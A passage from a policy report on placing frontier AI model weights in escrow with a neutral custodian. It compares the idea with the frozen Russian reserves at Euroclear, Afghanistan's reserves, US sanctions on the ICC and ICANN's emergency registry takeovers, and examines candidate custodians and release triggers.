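Until December 2025, though, all the member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) explains. A single government could have ended it and released the money by voting no.

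### The interest

Euroclear reinvests the cash, where possible by depositing it with central banks. Annual figures from Interfax (2026) and the nine-month figure from Мамаев add up to about €20.7 billion of interest between 2022 and September 2026. The EU holds that Euroclear does not owe its clients interest on idle cash. On that view, the income is a windfall for Euroclear, and the EU can take most of it without touching Russian property.

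A 2024 regulation directed windfall profits from the frozen Russian assets at Euroclear to the EU to support Ukraine, starting with profits earned from 15 February of that year. In the first quarter of 2026 the assets earned €1.13 billion. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* reports that €744 million of this went to the EU for Ukraine and €270 million to Belgium in tax, and that Euroclear set aside €65 million. Most of the remainder covered costs caused by the sanctions. The EU has received about €8 billion in all. In October 2024 the G7 approved a €45 billion loan to Ukraine, to be repaid from future windfalls.

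### The fight over the principal

Using the €180 billion itself was much harder. In 2023 an EU working party saw "no credible legal avenue" for confiscating assets merely because they were frozen, according to Modern Diplomacy's *EU suddenly sees hurdles to seizing Russian assets* (2023). The European Commission therefore proposed a "reparations loan" in late 2025. Euroclear would have to lend the cash to the EU without interest, and the EU would lend it to Ukraine, which would repay only once Russia paid reparations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Russia would keep its claim against Euroclear, so the loan would not formally confiscate its assets.

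The danger was that the sanctions would end before Russia paid reparations. Euroclear would then owe Russia the money at once and hold only an EU promise in its place. Euroclear Bank's equity at the end of 2025 was €7.6 billion, about four per cent of the Russian assets on its books. Belgian taxpayers might have had to pay any damages that Russia won. The German Marshall Fund's *Another Freeze* (2025) connects Belgium's resistance to its experience in 2008, when banks including Fortis collapsed.

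Bart De Wever, Belgium's prime minister, said the plan could go ahead if the EU protected Euroclear, shared the cost of lawsuits and got similar commitments from the other countries holding Russian assets. He and the European Central Bank also worried that investors would see the loan as expropriation.

On 12 December 2025, EU governments replaced the freeze, which had to be renewed every six months, with an emergency regulation that lasts as long as the economic risks do. They adopted it by majority vote, so one government can no longer end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Later that month they dropped the reparations loan "at this stage", in Euroclear Bank's words, and agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly for Ukraine. The final terms, settled in April 2026, leave open the possibility of using the Russian assets for repayment.

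### Russia's lawsuits

The Russian central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow that December. After a closed trial the court awarded it 18.2 trillion roubles, roughly €200 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Euroclear lost its appeal on 16 July 2026. It doesn't recognise the court's jurisdiction, but Russia could try to enforce the judgment against Euroclear's property in Russia or in a third country. On 23 July the EU changed its sanctions rules to let European courts forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Коммерсантъ's *Echos* (2026).

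Euroclear brought its own case in Brussels in June to block the Moscow ruling. The Russian central bank has since asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters. The bank suspects that Euroclear helped EU officials write the July changes and wants documents that would prove it. The court will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

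The central bank challenged the freeze itself at the General Court of the EU in Luxembourg on 27 February 2026, objecting that the December regulation also prevents it from enforcing any court decision (Interfax, *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court*, 2026). In May it filed a second challenge there, against the regulation behind the €90 billion loan. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment yet.

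Politicians have not settled the matter either. In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain asked the EU to reconsider using the frozen assets. De Wever told Belgian MPs on 21 October that he was "certain" the Commission would not reopen the debate, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). He could not rule out that other governments would try to reopen it.

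### Does state immunity forbid a freeze?

The Russian central bank says the freeze violates sovereign immunity, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia challenges regulation that blocks transfer of assets*. Its argument is serious because central bank property has unusually strong protection from execution. A creditor who wins a case against a foreign state can often seize that state's commercial property, such as a cargo it is selling. Reserves are better protected because they serve a public purpose, and few countries would keep them abroad if aggrieved bondholders could seize them.

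The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States, adopted in 2004, classes central bank property as non-commercial, but it has been slow to gather the ratifications it needs. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects property that a foreign central bank holds for its own account, unless the bank or its government has waived the protection. Belgium's Judicial Code similarly protects central bank property, except for assets used only for private business.

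Defenders of the freeze reply that these rules restrain only courts. The UN Convention forbids attachment and execution "in connection with a proceeding before a court". The EU froze the reserves by regulation, with no creditor and no judgment, so on this reading immunity did not apply. Governments have also long frozen assets this way. President Carter froze those of Iran's central bank in 1979, in the dispute that led to the Algiers escrow.

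Critics find this argument too convenient because it lets ministers tie up a central bank's money for years when a judge may not do so for a day, though the owner suffers the same loss. The International Court of Justice could have clarified some of this when Iran sued the United States over the assets of Iran's central bank. In 2023 the court found that it had no jurisdiction over that part of the case, because the treaty Iran relied on protected companies and the central bank was not one. The defenders probably have the better case on the wording alone, but no international court has confirmed it.

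Even if immunity covers freezes, the EU could call this one a countermeasure. International law sometimes lets a state break an obligation towards another state to make that state stop a more serious breach. The conditions set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001 require a countermeasure to be proportionate, aim at bringing the wrongdoer back into compliance, and end when the wrongdoer complies. It must also be reversible as far as possible.

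A freeze meets the last condition, reversibility, fairly easily, because the EU can lift it and Russia still owns the money. Confiscation does not meet it. The reparations loan was an attempt to meet it, but the loan would have been reversible only if someone could provide €180 billion when Russia became entitled to it.

The harder objection is that Ukraine, not Belgium, is the injured state. The Commission's articles clearly allow the injured state to take countermeasures but leave open whether others may do so on its behalf. Supporters argue that the ban on aggression is an obligation to every state, and that many governments have imposed sanctions over wrongs done to others. Opponents worry that any powerful group of states could then appoint itself enforcer. The scale and openness of Russia's invasion make this a better case for third-party countermeasures than most, but it would be a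 poor precedent for a dispute in which the wrongdoing was in doubt.

### Afghanistan's reserves

Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when the government fell. In February 2022 President Biden formally blocked the money and set aside $3.5 billion for the benefit of the Afghan people. He left the rest in New York, where families of victims of the 11 September attacks were trying to collect on court judgments against the Taliban.

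A federal judge rejected the families' claim in February 2023. He held that the central bank's immunity protected the money, and that he could not treat the Taliban as Afghanistan's government when the president had not. Creditors therefore could not take the reserves, but a presidential order still prevented the central bank from using them.

The $3.5 billion went to the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation set up in Geneva in September 2022, with an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. It has four trustees: a US government official, a Swiss government official and two Afghan economists, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, who once ran Afghanistan's central bank, and Shah Mehrabi, a member of the bank's governing council. They can spend the money only by unanimous vote. Possible uses include electricity imports, new banknotes and debts to international lenders. The money could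 eventually return to the central bank if the bank showed that it was free of political influence and had proper controls against money laundering.

By early 2025 interest had raised the Fund to nearly $4 billion, and it had paid out nothing for the benefit of Afghans. The trustees had reasons for caution, since the Taliban controlled the central bank and a large payment might have helped them. Saving the money for a better government is also defensible. But the voting rule made inaction likely because all four trustees had to agree. If each trustee would approve a sound proposal 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would agree 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), whereas three or more would agree 82 per cent of the time.

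In the two-step game above, an escrow deters a cut-off only if the chance of release is above one half. Requiring four trustees to agree unanimously would put the chance below that even if each were fairly willing. Release is less likely still because one trustee represents the government that blocked the money. Moving the reserves to Switzerland changed the custodian but left the United States with a veto, much as it had over Iran's money in Qatar.

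### Do depositors leave?

A host state would have a strong reason not to freeze reserves if doing so frightened other depositors away. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November 2026 that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). She was arguing against confiscation, which Euroclear could not survive however much capital it had.

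Euroclear's accounts show little sign so far that clients are withdrawing their assets. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives more than €45 trillion of group-wide assets in custody, up from less than €38 trillion at the end of 2021. Rising prices explain part of that growth, and private investors own most of the assets, so a few central banks could have left without much effect on the total. In the same six months, the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost Euroclear €18 million in lost business, less than two per cent of its underlying business income, and €146 million in direct costs. Interest on the Russian assets was €2.3 billion.

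The euro's share of the reserves whose currency governments disclose fell from 20.6 per cent at the end of 2021 to 19.8 per cent at the end of 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund. On about $11.5 trillion of such reserves, that is a shift of roughly $90 billion. The freeze probably accounts for only some of it, because exchange rates and interest rates also move these shares. The dollar's share fell by a similar amount.

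Fear of a freeze shows most clearly in gold, because no foreign government can block gold in a country's own vault. The World Gold Council estimates that central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice the usual amount in the decade before. Over those three years they bought around 1,700 tonnes more than usual, worth about $115 billion at the prices of the time. India increased the gold in its own vaults from about 301 tonnes in March 2023 to 510 in September 2024, mostly by shipping it home from abroad. In a 2023 survey by the fund manager Invesco, 68 per cent of central banks kept gold at home, up from 50 per cent in 2020.

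Some of this buying was a hedge against inflation, and some of the new gold stayed in London. Even if fear of sanctions explained all of the buying, that would be about one per cent of the world's reserves. Depositors have moved a little, but there has been no general exit. One reason may be that the countries issuing the main reserve currencies froze Russia's money together, so a central bank that wanted to leave had few other places to put its reserves. A confiscation might provoke a stronger reaction, and the figures since 2022 do not rule that out.

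A country that hosted an AI custodian would have less to fear than Belgium because it would risk losing one small institution rather than a large financial industry. The custodian's beneficiaries would be few and might have no other source of a frontier model.

### Forbidding the release of weights

A host state could defeat a weight escrow without touching the store, by prohibiting the custodian from releasing the weights. The promises Luxembourg made to Estonia forbid search, seizure and execution, and a ban on release is arguably none of these. An escrow agreement would also need the host to promise to let the weights leave, much as Kazakhstan undertook not to obstruct the movement of the uranium. The host would have to promise not to apply sanctions to the custodian for releasing them, too. The agreement should say that no party may suspend these promises as a countermeasure. Otherwise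 the host could accuse the beneficiary of an earlier breach, block the release and claim to be enforcing the law.

An EU member might not be able to keep such a promise on its own. The December 2025 regulation shows that a majority of EU governments can freeze assets in one member's territory for economic reasons, even if that member objects. A custodian in Luxembourg would therefore want a commitment from the EU as well.

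A short freeze would be enough, because models lose value quickly. Suppose the host delays release until the weights are worth a fraction *v* of their original value, and the supplier state's loss shrinks in proportion. In the two-step game, the supplier then gets 9 − 6*v* from a cut-off and 6 from continuing access, so the escrow no longer deters a cut-off once *v* falls to one half. If a model loses half its value in six months, a six-month freeze removes the deterrent. The EU imposed its first ban within four days of the invasion, while the Russian central bank's case in Luxembourg has been running since February 2026.

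Storing copies of the weights in several countries would help only if the hosts were unlikely to act together. The EU, the rest of the G7 and their allies all froze Russian reserves, so spreading the money among them did not protect it. A custodian with copies in three countries that all depend on the supplier state could face the same prohibition in each.

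## Who could hold the weights, and what would protect the custodian

A custodian of weights would have to withstand both the host state, which controls the territory where the weights are stored, and the supplier state, which can threaten the custodian from abroad. The job could go to an existing international organisation, a new treaty body, a neutral state's agency or central bank, a private escrow firm, a foundation, or several custodians in rival countries. Of these, international organisations generally have the strongest legal protection.

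### What immunity covers

An international organisation has to be based on some state's territory. To stop that state from controlling it, the members agree on privileges and immunities, which are promises to keep their courts, police and officials away from the organisation's work. The usual model is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. It can be usefully compared with the agreements of CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, and those of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks.

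The UN is immune from suit unless it expressly waives that immunity, so a developer could not get a local judge to stop a UN body from releasing weights. But people the UN harms cannot sue it either. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim by Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic, and the UN had already refused to consider compensating them.

CERN and the Basel bank accept more exceptions to their immunity. The bank's business partners can sue it over banking transactions unless they have agreed to arbitration, and CERN has no immunity from the enforcement of certain arbitration awards. If a weight custodian copied CERN, a developer could win damages in arbitration for weights the custodian carelessly lost, but nobody could ask a judge to block a release.

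Under the 1946 convention, the UN keeps its immunity from execution, which protects its property, even after waiving immunity from suit. The convention also protects that property from interference by governments and parliaments as well as courts. This would rule out the argument used to defend the freeze of Russian assets, that immunity applies only to court action.

The 1930 charter of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel is even closer to what an escrow needs. It protects deposits entrusted to the bank "in time of peace and in time of war" and rules out restrictions on exporting gold or currency. If a host state made the same promise about weights, it could not lawfully forbid their release.

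The UN's premises and archives are inviolable, and the archives include documents it holds but does not own. Its staff have immunity for what they say and do in their official capacity, but only the most senior have full diplomatic immunity. The local police could therefore arrest a junior engineer for drunk driving, but not for obeying an order to release weights. Estonia's technicians in Luxembourg do not have immunity even for official acts.

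These immunities belong to the organisation, which can waive them. The UN Secretary-General must waive a staff member's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. At CERN, the Council of member states can waive the organisation's own immunity. A supplier state might press a custodian's board to waive the custodian's immunity, so an escrow treaty should forbid any waiver that would let a court stop or punish a release.

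The host still has considerable power. It issues the visas, and its law governs the electricity company, the landlord and the guards. CERN's protocol and the Swiss agreement with the Bank for International Settlements also let the state take measures for its security. A host that wanted to please the supplier state could argue that releasing a powerful model threatened its security, unless the treaty excluded that argument.

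A host country can disrupt an organisation by controlling who enters. The member states of the International Criminal Court (ICC) had planned to hold their 2026 assembly at UN headquarters in New York. They moved it to The Hague because of American sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions on some delegations, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

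### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It has 125 member states, and its agreement with the Netherlands protects its premises, archives, funds and staff. The United States never joined the court and never agreed to those protections. In February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people involved in its work against Americans and their allies.

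By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people and groups under that order, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026). Thirteen were judges and officials of the court, and the others were the UN expert Francesca Albanese and three Palestinian human rights groups.

The sanctions freeze any American assets their targets have and largely cut them off from the US financial system, to which almost all international banks are closely tied, according to The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer*. They also make daily life difficult. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC, said in 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. His immunity did not help, because no court or police force had acted against him.

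On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The Treasury also issued four licences that exempt some dealings with the court. One lets companies keep supporting its operations for 180 days, and the others cover information technology, pensions and detainees.

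The 180-day licence expires on 7 April 2027. The State Department has presented the delay as time for the court's members to address American concerns, according to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). Some members appear willing to discuss changes. *ICC discusses planned US sanctions*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post from 30 November, describes an idea to exempt soldiers on international missions from prosecution, though diplomats said there was no concrete proposal to amend the court's founding treaty. A supplier state could similarly threaten an escrow's custodian until its members agreed to narrow the release triggers.

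The sanctions can also reach people and companies outside the United States in two ways, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order*. A foreigner is liable for causing an American to break the sanctions, which could happen if a payment passed through a bank in New York. The United States can also sanction anyone who gives "material support" to a sanctioned person.

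This puts the court's Dutch bank, ABN Amro, in a difficult position. Its clearing division, which settles share trades, has a large American business and made a net profit of €298 million in 2025, according to *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The court's entire annual budget is only about €200 million, so the bank could lose much more in the United States than it could earn from the court. The bank still faces this risk even though the Dutch state is its largest shareholder.

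The EU could respond with its blocking statute, which would forbid European companies to comply with the American measures. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it a last resort in September, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister Berendsen* (2026). After the court itself was put on the list, his government pressed the EU to prepare protective measures. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission on 3 November to activate the statute before the licence expired. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December.

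The statute might not work anyway. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), expects most companies to accept an EU fine rather than lose access to the American financial system. The EU applied the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but many large European companies still left Iran.

American courts have offered little relief from the sanctions so far. In May 2026 a district court ordered the government to take Albanese off the sanctions list, but an appeals court suspended the order nine days later. She was reportedly back on the list by 28 May, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court*. Three International Criminal Court judges filed their own suit in June.

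Unlike the ICC, a weight custodian would presumably have the United States' agreement. The escrow treaty should therefore bar every supplier state from sanctioning the custodian, its staff or its contractors for carrying out a release. Such sanctions would then be unlawful under international law, though Congress could still override the treaty in American courts by passing a later statute.

Sanctions would also have to work before the release, since they cannot bring the weights back. But the threat of sanctions might be enough, as it already is for some of the court's suppliers. Sexton says companies will be looking to leave even while the licences are in force, because the United States can withdraw them at any time. And a custodian may have more than one powerful enemy. Russia has also sanctioned the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president,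 senior lawyer*).

### The gold that went to Germany

The ICC's immunities were too weak to protect it from an outside government, while the Basel bank's protected a transfer in 1939 that should never have happened.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, German officials forced the directors of Czechoslovakia's central bank to sign two orders about gold in the Bank of England's vaults in London. The first was for the Bank for International Settlements in Basel to transfer about 23 tonnes, which it held there on Czechoslovakia's behalf, to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The second concerned almost 27 tonnes that the Bank of England held in Czechoslovakia's own name.

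The first order came from a genuine customer and had valid signatures, so the Basel bank carried it out. Germany soon disposed of the gold through Belgium, the Netherlands and the London market. The second order failed because the British government had responded to the invasion by telling banks to block Czechoslovak assets.

That block did not cover gold held in the Basel bank's name. When members of Parliament protested, the chancellor, Sir John Simon, said that the treaties protecting the bank prevented the government from stopping the transfer. Germany therefore failed to get the gold that had less legal protection.

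The bank's managers could say that they had treated Czechoslovakia like any other customer. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England and a director of the Basel bank, opposed bringing governments into its business. But an institution that obeys every properly signed order will also obey whoever can force the customer to sign. The bank wasn't entirely disinterested either, since the Reichsbank had seats on its board and the bank had large investments in Germany.

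The Basel bank acted differently in 1940, after the Soviet Union occupied the Baltic states. When ordered to transfer their gold to the Soviet state bank, it refused and kept the gold until the three countries were independent again. The bank could therefore refuse an order, at least when it questioned whether the order expressed the owner's wishes.

An escrow treaty could prevent a repeat of the 1939 transfer by allowing the custodian to release weights only to the beneficiary state, even if the beneficiary asks it to send them to another state. An occupier could still obtain a released copy once it reached the beneficiary's data centre, so the custodian would also need the power to suspend a release to occupied territory.

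### Three meanings of neutrality

People use "neutral" to mean at least three different things, and a custodian might have one of these qualities without the others.

The first is having **no stake in the outcome**. A private escrow firm gets the same annual fee whether or not it releases the deposit, so it has no obvious reason to favour either side. But if one side can threaten the firm, the firm has a strong interest in avoiding a release.

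Equal treatment means applying the same rules to everyone, as the Basel bank tried to do in 1939. It protects a small beneficiary from favouritism, but the rules have to cover coercion and occupation as well as ordinary requests.

A weight escrow most needs a custodian that can resist pressure, and a reputation for neutrality is weak evidence that it can. Switzerland's neutrality means staying out of wars and military alliances, but it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services that March. There were good reasons for both decisions, but they suggest that neither Switzerland nor the bank would be certain to defy a broad Western coalition.

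These qualities can also conflict. A custodian run by the beneficiary states would have good reason to resist the supplier, but its stake in the outcome might lead it to release the weights too readily. One solution is to have a party with no stake decide whether to release the weights, and a party that is hard to intimidate carry out the release. This was the arrangement in 1981, when the Algerian government certified the hostages' departure and the Bank of England moved the money.

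### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are rough judgments, and a well-drafted agreement could improve some of them.

| Custodian | Safety from the host | Safety from the supplier state | Technical skill | Accountability | Speed of setting up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing international organisation | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| New treaty body | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
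| Neutral state's agency or central bank | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Private escrow firm | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Foundation | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Several custodians in rival countries | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |

An existing organisation already has immunities, auditors and member states to answer to. The IAEA also has experience of holding a reserve for others, though of uranium rather than software. But the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and could withhold the money. The Bank for International Settlements earns its own income, and the US Federal Reserve has a seat on its board, so US sanctions on the bank would hurt an institution the United States uses. The seat would also give the United States, as the supplier state, some influence inside the bank.

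A new treaty body could hire the right engineers and avoid American suppliers from the start. Its main drawback is delay. The fuel bank took nine years to fill after its approval, even though an experienced organisation backed it.

A neutral state's central bank could start much sooner, because it already has vaults, security staff and funding. Sanctions on it would disrupt markets far beyond its country, so the supplier state might hesitate to impose them. But the custodian would be part of the host state, and if the host's parliament passed a law against the release, the central bank would normally have to obey.

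A private firm is the quickest choice and probably the best at testing software. But it can resign, and its owners will not want to lose their American business over one customer. A foundation has no shareholders, but it is subject to local law and may answer to few people besides its trustees and a regulator. The Fund for the Afghan People shows that a foundation can open within months and then fail to pay out for years.

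The strengths of these candidates are easy to combine. A treaty body could own the deposit and decide whether to release it, while a private firm tested each new version under contract. If the firm resigned, it would be inconvenient but would not stop a release. A central bank could hold the deposit while states negotiated the treaty.

### Several stores

Dividing the work among several custodians would make it harder for one government to stop a release, but how much harder depends on how many have to act. The table shows the chance of a release with three custodians who decide independently, if each is 40 or 60 per cent likely to act when it should.

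| Custodians needed | Each 40 per cent likely to act | Each 60 per cent likely to act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 78 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Any two of three | 35 per cent | 65 per cent |
| All three | 6 per cent | 22 per cent |

In the two-step game, the escrow deters a cut-off only if the chance of release is above one half. If each custodian alone is too timid to meet that threshold, requiring two of three to agree makes release slightly less likely. Letting any one of them act solves that problem, but a single bribed or mistaken custodian could then release the weights wrongly.

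The assumption most likely to fail is that the three custodians would act independently. If they all gave in to pressure together, as the countries holding Russia's reserves acted together in 2022, the chance of release would be about the same as with one custodian. Choosing rival countries reduces this risk, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept a custodian in China. The realistic choice is among countries such as Switzerland, Brazil and India, which are less likely to follow one another but all have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the United States.

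### Staff, standing instructions and money

A staff of mixed nationality makes it harder for any one government to control the custodian through its citizens. But American sanctions bind Americans wherever they work, so an American employee might have to stop helping as soon as the United States sanctioned the custodian. No step in a release should depend on a national of the supplier state, or on one particular person from any country.

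The depositor should irrevocably consent to release when it signs the agreement. The custodian would then act as soon as the certifier confirmed the trigger, without further approval from the developer, the host or its own board. This would also help the staff, who could truthfully tell an angry government that they had no discretion. The release instructions would also have to include the two exceptions learned from 1939, occupation and transfer to another state.

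The beneficiary could also store the encrypted weights in advance, so that the custodian holds only the key and releases the weights by handing it over. A common type of key is 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so an ambassador could copy it onto a sheet of paper. Customs officers, airlines and cloud companies would then have no chance to interfere with the delivery. However, anyone who stole the key and had access to the encrypted files would get the model too.

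Money is easier to arrange in advance than staff. If a store cost €10 million a year, the members could pay €50 million at the start to cover five years, so a supplier state could not close the store by withholding its contribution. Choosing where to keep the money is harder. ABN Amro's position suggests avoiding commercial banks with a large American business. An account at the host's central bank, in the host's own currency, would be safer, provided the host had promised not to freeze it.

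The custodian would also need to buy spare chips and other parts before any dispute, and choose software that runs without contacting its maker for permission. An ICC official has said that over 90 per cent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the beginning of 2025, according to Sexton. He thinks complete separation is nearly impossible for the court, which has to send investigators abroad and make payments around the world. A small store that rarely communicates with anyone could get much closer to complete separation, though it would probably still run on American-designed chips.

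## Defining the events that release the weights

A developer that consents in advance to a release has to define the event that triggers it. A narrow definition could leave the supplier state able to cut off access in some way that doesn't trigger the release, while a broad one could permanently give another state the weights because of a software fault or an unpaid bill.

### Five kinds of trigger

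A measured outage is the most direct trigger. Test computers keep sending requests to the model, and the custodian releases the weights if too many requests fail for too long. The supplier could cheat by answering only the test computers, and the beneficiary by blocking its own connection. The custodian would therefore need to test the beneficiary's real accounts, both from inside the country and from neutral territory, and compare them with an ordinary customer's account in the supplier state. If the beneficiary's accounts work only from neutral territory, the beneficiary can route its traffic that way while engineers look for the fault. If they fail from both places and the ordinary account works, the supplier has probably singled the beneficiary out. However, the tests cannot show whether the reason is, for example, a government order or an unpaid bill.

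A trigger based on a legal act fires when the supplier state issues an order, a law or a licence refusal that stops the service. The custodian can read the text, so a beneficiary would find it hard to fake. But the supplier state can hide the act by sending a private letter, or avoid the trigger by making an informal request, as with GPT-5.6. The June 2026 order became public the same day because Anthropic announced it. A US official then confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A developer under orders to stay silent could not have made that announcement. The trigger could also fire on an order that a court suspends before anyone loses access.

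A breach of agreed terms is a broader trigger. The access agreement might promise a certain speed, price or model version, and the custodian would compare that promise with what the developer delivered. Each side holds some of the evidence, such as usage logs and invoices, and could withhold or alter it. The custodian's most likely error is to treat an ordinary commercial dispute as a cut-off of access.

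If a certifier's statement triggers the release, the custodian only has to check a signature, as Algeria's central bank did in 1981. But the certifier still has to find out what happened. Either government could bribe or threaten the certifier, and a frightened certifier will probably err by doing nothing.

Under a missed-renewal trigger, the developer sends the custodian a signed message every week, and the custodian releases the weights if the messages stop. The supplier state then gains nothing by ordering the developer to break off contact, but it could order the developer to cut off the service and keep sending the messages. The custodian could also release the weights by mistake if a hacker blocks the messages or a clerk forgets to send one.

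### How ICANN takes over a failing registry

Internet domain names already have a working system of this kind. A company called a registry runs each ending, such as .com, and keeps the record of who has registered which name. If the registry fails, every address with that ending could stop working. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the Californian non-profit that coordinates the system, therefore makes registries deposit their data daily with an independent escrow agent. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) with Verisign for the new ending .web sets thresholds for an emergency takeover.

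| Function | What it does | Emergency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name service (DNS) | Directs users to the right computer | 4 hours of downtime in a week |
| DNS security (DNSSEC) | Proves that the directions are genuine | 4 hours in a week |
| Registration system | Lets sellers create and renew names | 24 hours in a week |
| Registration data service (long known as Whois) | Shows who has registered a name | 24 hours in a week |
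| Data escrow | Keeps a current copy with an outside agent | Several, including a faulty weekly deposit still unrepaired seven days after notice |

Downtime adds up over the week, so a registry cannot reset the total by restoring service for an hour. ICANN's test computers query the domain name service every minute from several regions. The service counts as down if at least 51 per cent of them find it unavailable, and ICANN discards the result if fewer than 20 are active. With exactly 20 active, at least 11 must find the service unavailable, so one broken test computer cannot cause a takeover. The registry may not give the test computers special treatment. When downtime reaches a tenth of the threshold (24 minutes for the domain name service), ICANN's emergency staff contact the registry to help find the fault.

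The measurement is automatic, but ICANN decides whether to act on it. Once a registry passes a threshold, ICANN "may" appoint an emergency operator, and the escrow agent must supply the data within 24 hours of ICANN's notice. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* page lists Britain's Nominet, Canada's CIRA and China's CNNIC as standby operators.

Seven top-level domains had gone into emergency operation by July 2024, according to Nominet, which runs all of them. The first was .wed, which ICANN (2017) handed to Nominet in December 2017 after its registration data service failed. The registry, Atgron, had deliberately turned the service off for a week, hoping to keep its 39 remaining names working, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. ICANN (2023) announced that .desi, with nearly 1,900 names, went into emergency operation in October 2023 at its operator's request.

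On 3 July 2024, ICANN took over the top-level domain .nowruz because its registration data service had been down for longer than the threshold for a takeover (ICANN, 2024). Four other top-level domains with the same operator had also passed the threshold. ICANN did not take these over at first because nobody had registered a name under them, but it did so the following week.

A registry can also exceed a threshold and keep its domain. Domain Incite reports that the .gdn domain, which had about 11,000 names, exceeded the 24-hour limit in March and April 2021 and seems to have been down for about 36 hours in April 2022. ICANN sent breach notices but did not use its emergency powers.

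A depositor can set off a trigger on purpose, and the body that declares the emergency can decide not to act. ICANN's takeovers of registries were also easy cases, because the registries were tiny and no government was trying to prevent the takeovers. In its contract, ICANN promises to respect the orders of any competent court, which a custodian of weights could not safely do.

### Slow service, high prices and other hard cases

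A supplier can make a service useless by slowing it down, without switching it off. ICANN treats a reply as missing if it takes more than five times the permitted time, which for most domain name queries means two and a half seconds. A hostile supplier could stay within that limit by making every reply take four times the permitted time. For AI, counting lost capacity would be better. If a ministry gets half the capacity it paid for, each day counts as half a day of outage, and a rule that releases the weights after seven days of outage takes effect after 14 days. If the ministry gets a fifth of the capacity, the rule takes effect after just under nine days.

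A supplier can effectively refuse access by charging a high enough price. Atgron sold .wed names to engaged couples for about $50 a year and charged $30,000 for renewal after the second year, because it wanted them to give the names up. Under the .web contract, ordinary price rises don't trigger a release. Verisign generally has to give sellers 180 days' notice of a higher renewal price, charge all of them the same, and let them renew for up to ten years at the old price. An access agreement could borrow those terms and release the weights only if the price was far above what customers in the supplier state pay. A new model that was expensive for everyone would then not count as a breach. Fable 5, for example, cost twice as much to run as the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, but that was its general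 list price.

A weaker version sold under the same name is harder to detect. When Fable 5 returned in July, it passed some routine coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic had warned at the June launch that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than five per cent of sessions. A custodian could detect a decline by regularly repeating the score comparison it used to check the deposit. But a genuine safety fix could also lower the score. If customers in the supplier state see the same drop, a fix is the more likely explanation, so the trigger should depend on the gap between domestic and foreign service.

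A supplier state might withhold a new model from the beneficiary but leave the old ones running. The custodian probably won't have the new weights either, so a release would give the beneficiary a model it can already use. The supplier would lose control over the old model, but that control is worth less every month. A better rule would require the developer to deposit each new model by the day it goes on sale, so that a missed deposit would count as a breach while the previous version was still valuable.

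The agreement must also specify which models the beneficiary is entitled to. If it covers every model on general sale in the supplier state, it includes Fable 5 but not the restricted Mythos 5.

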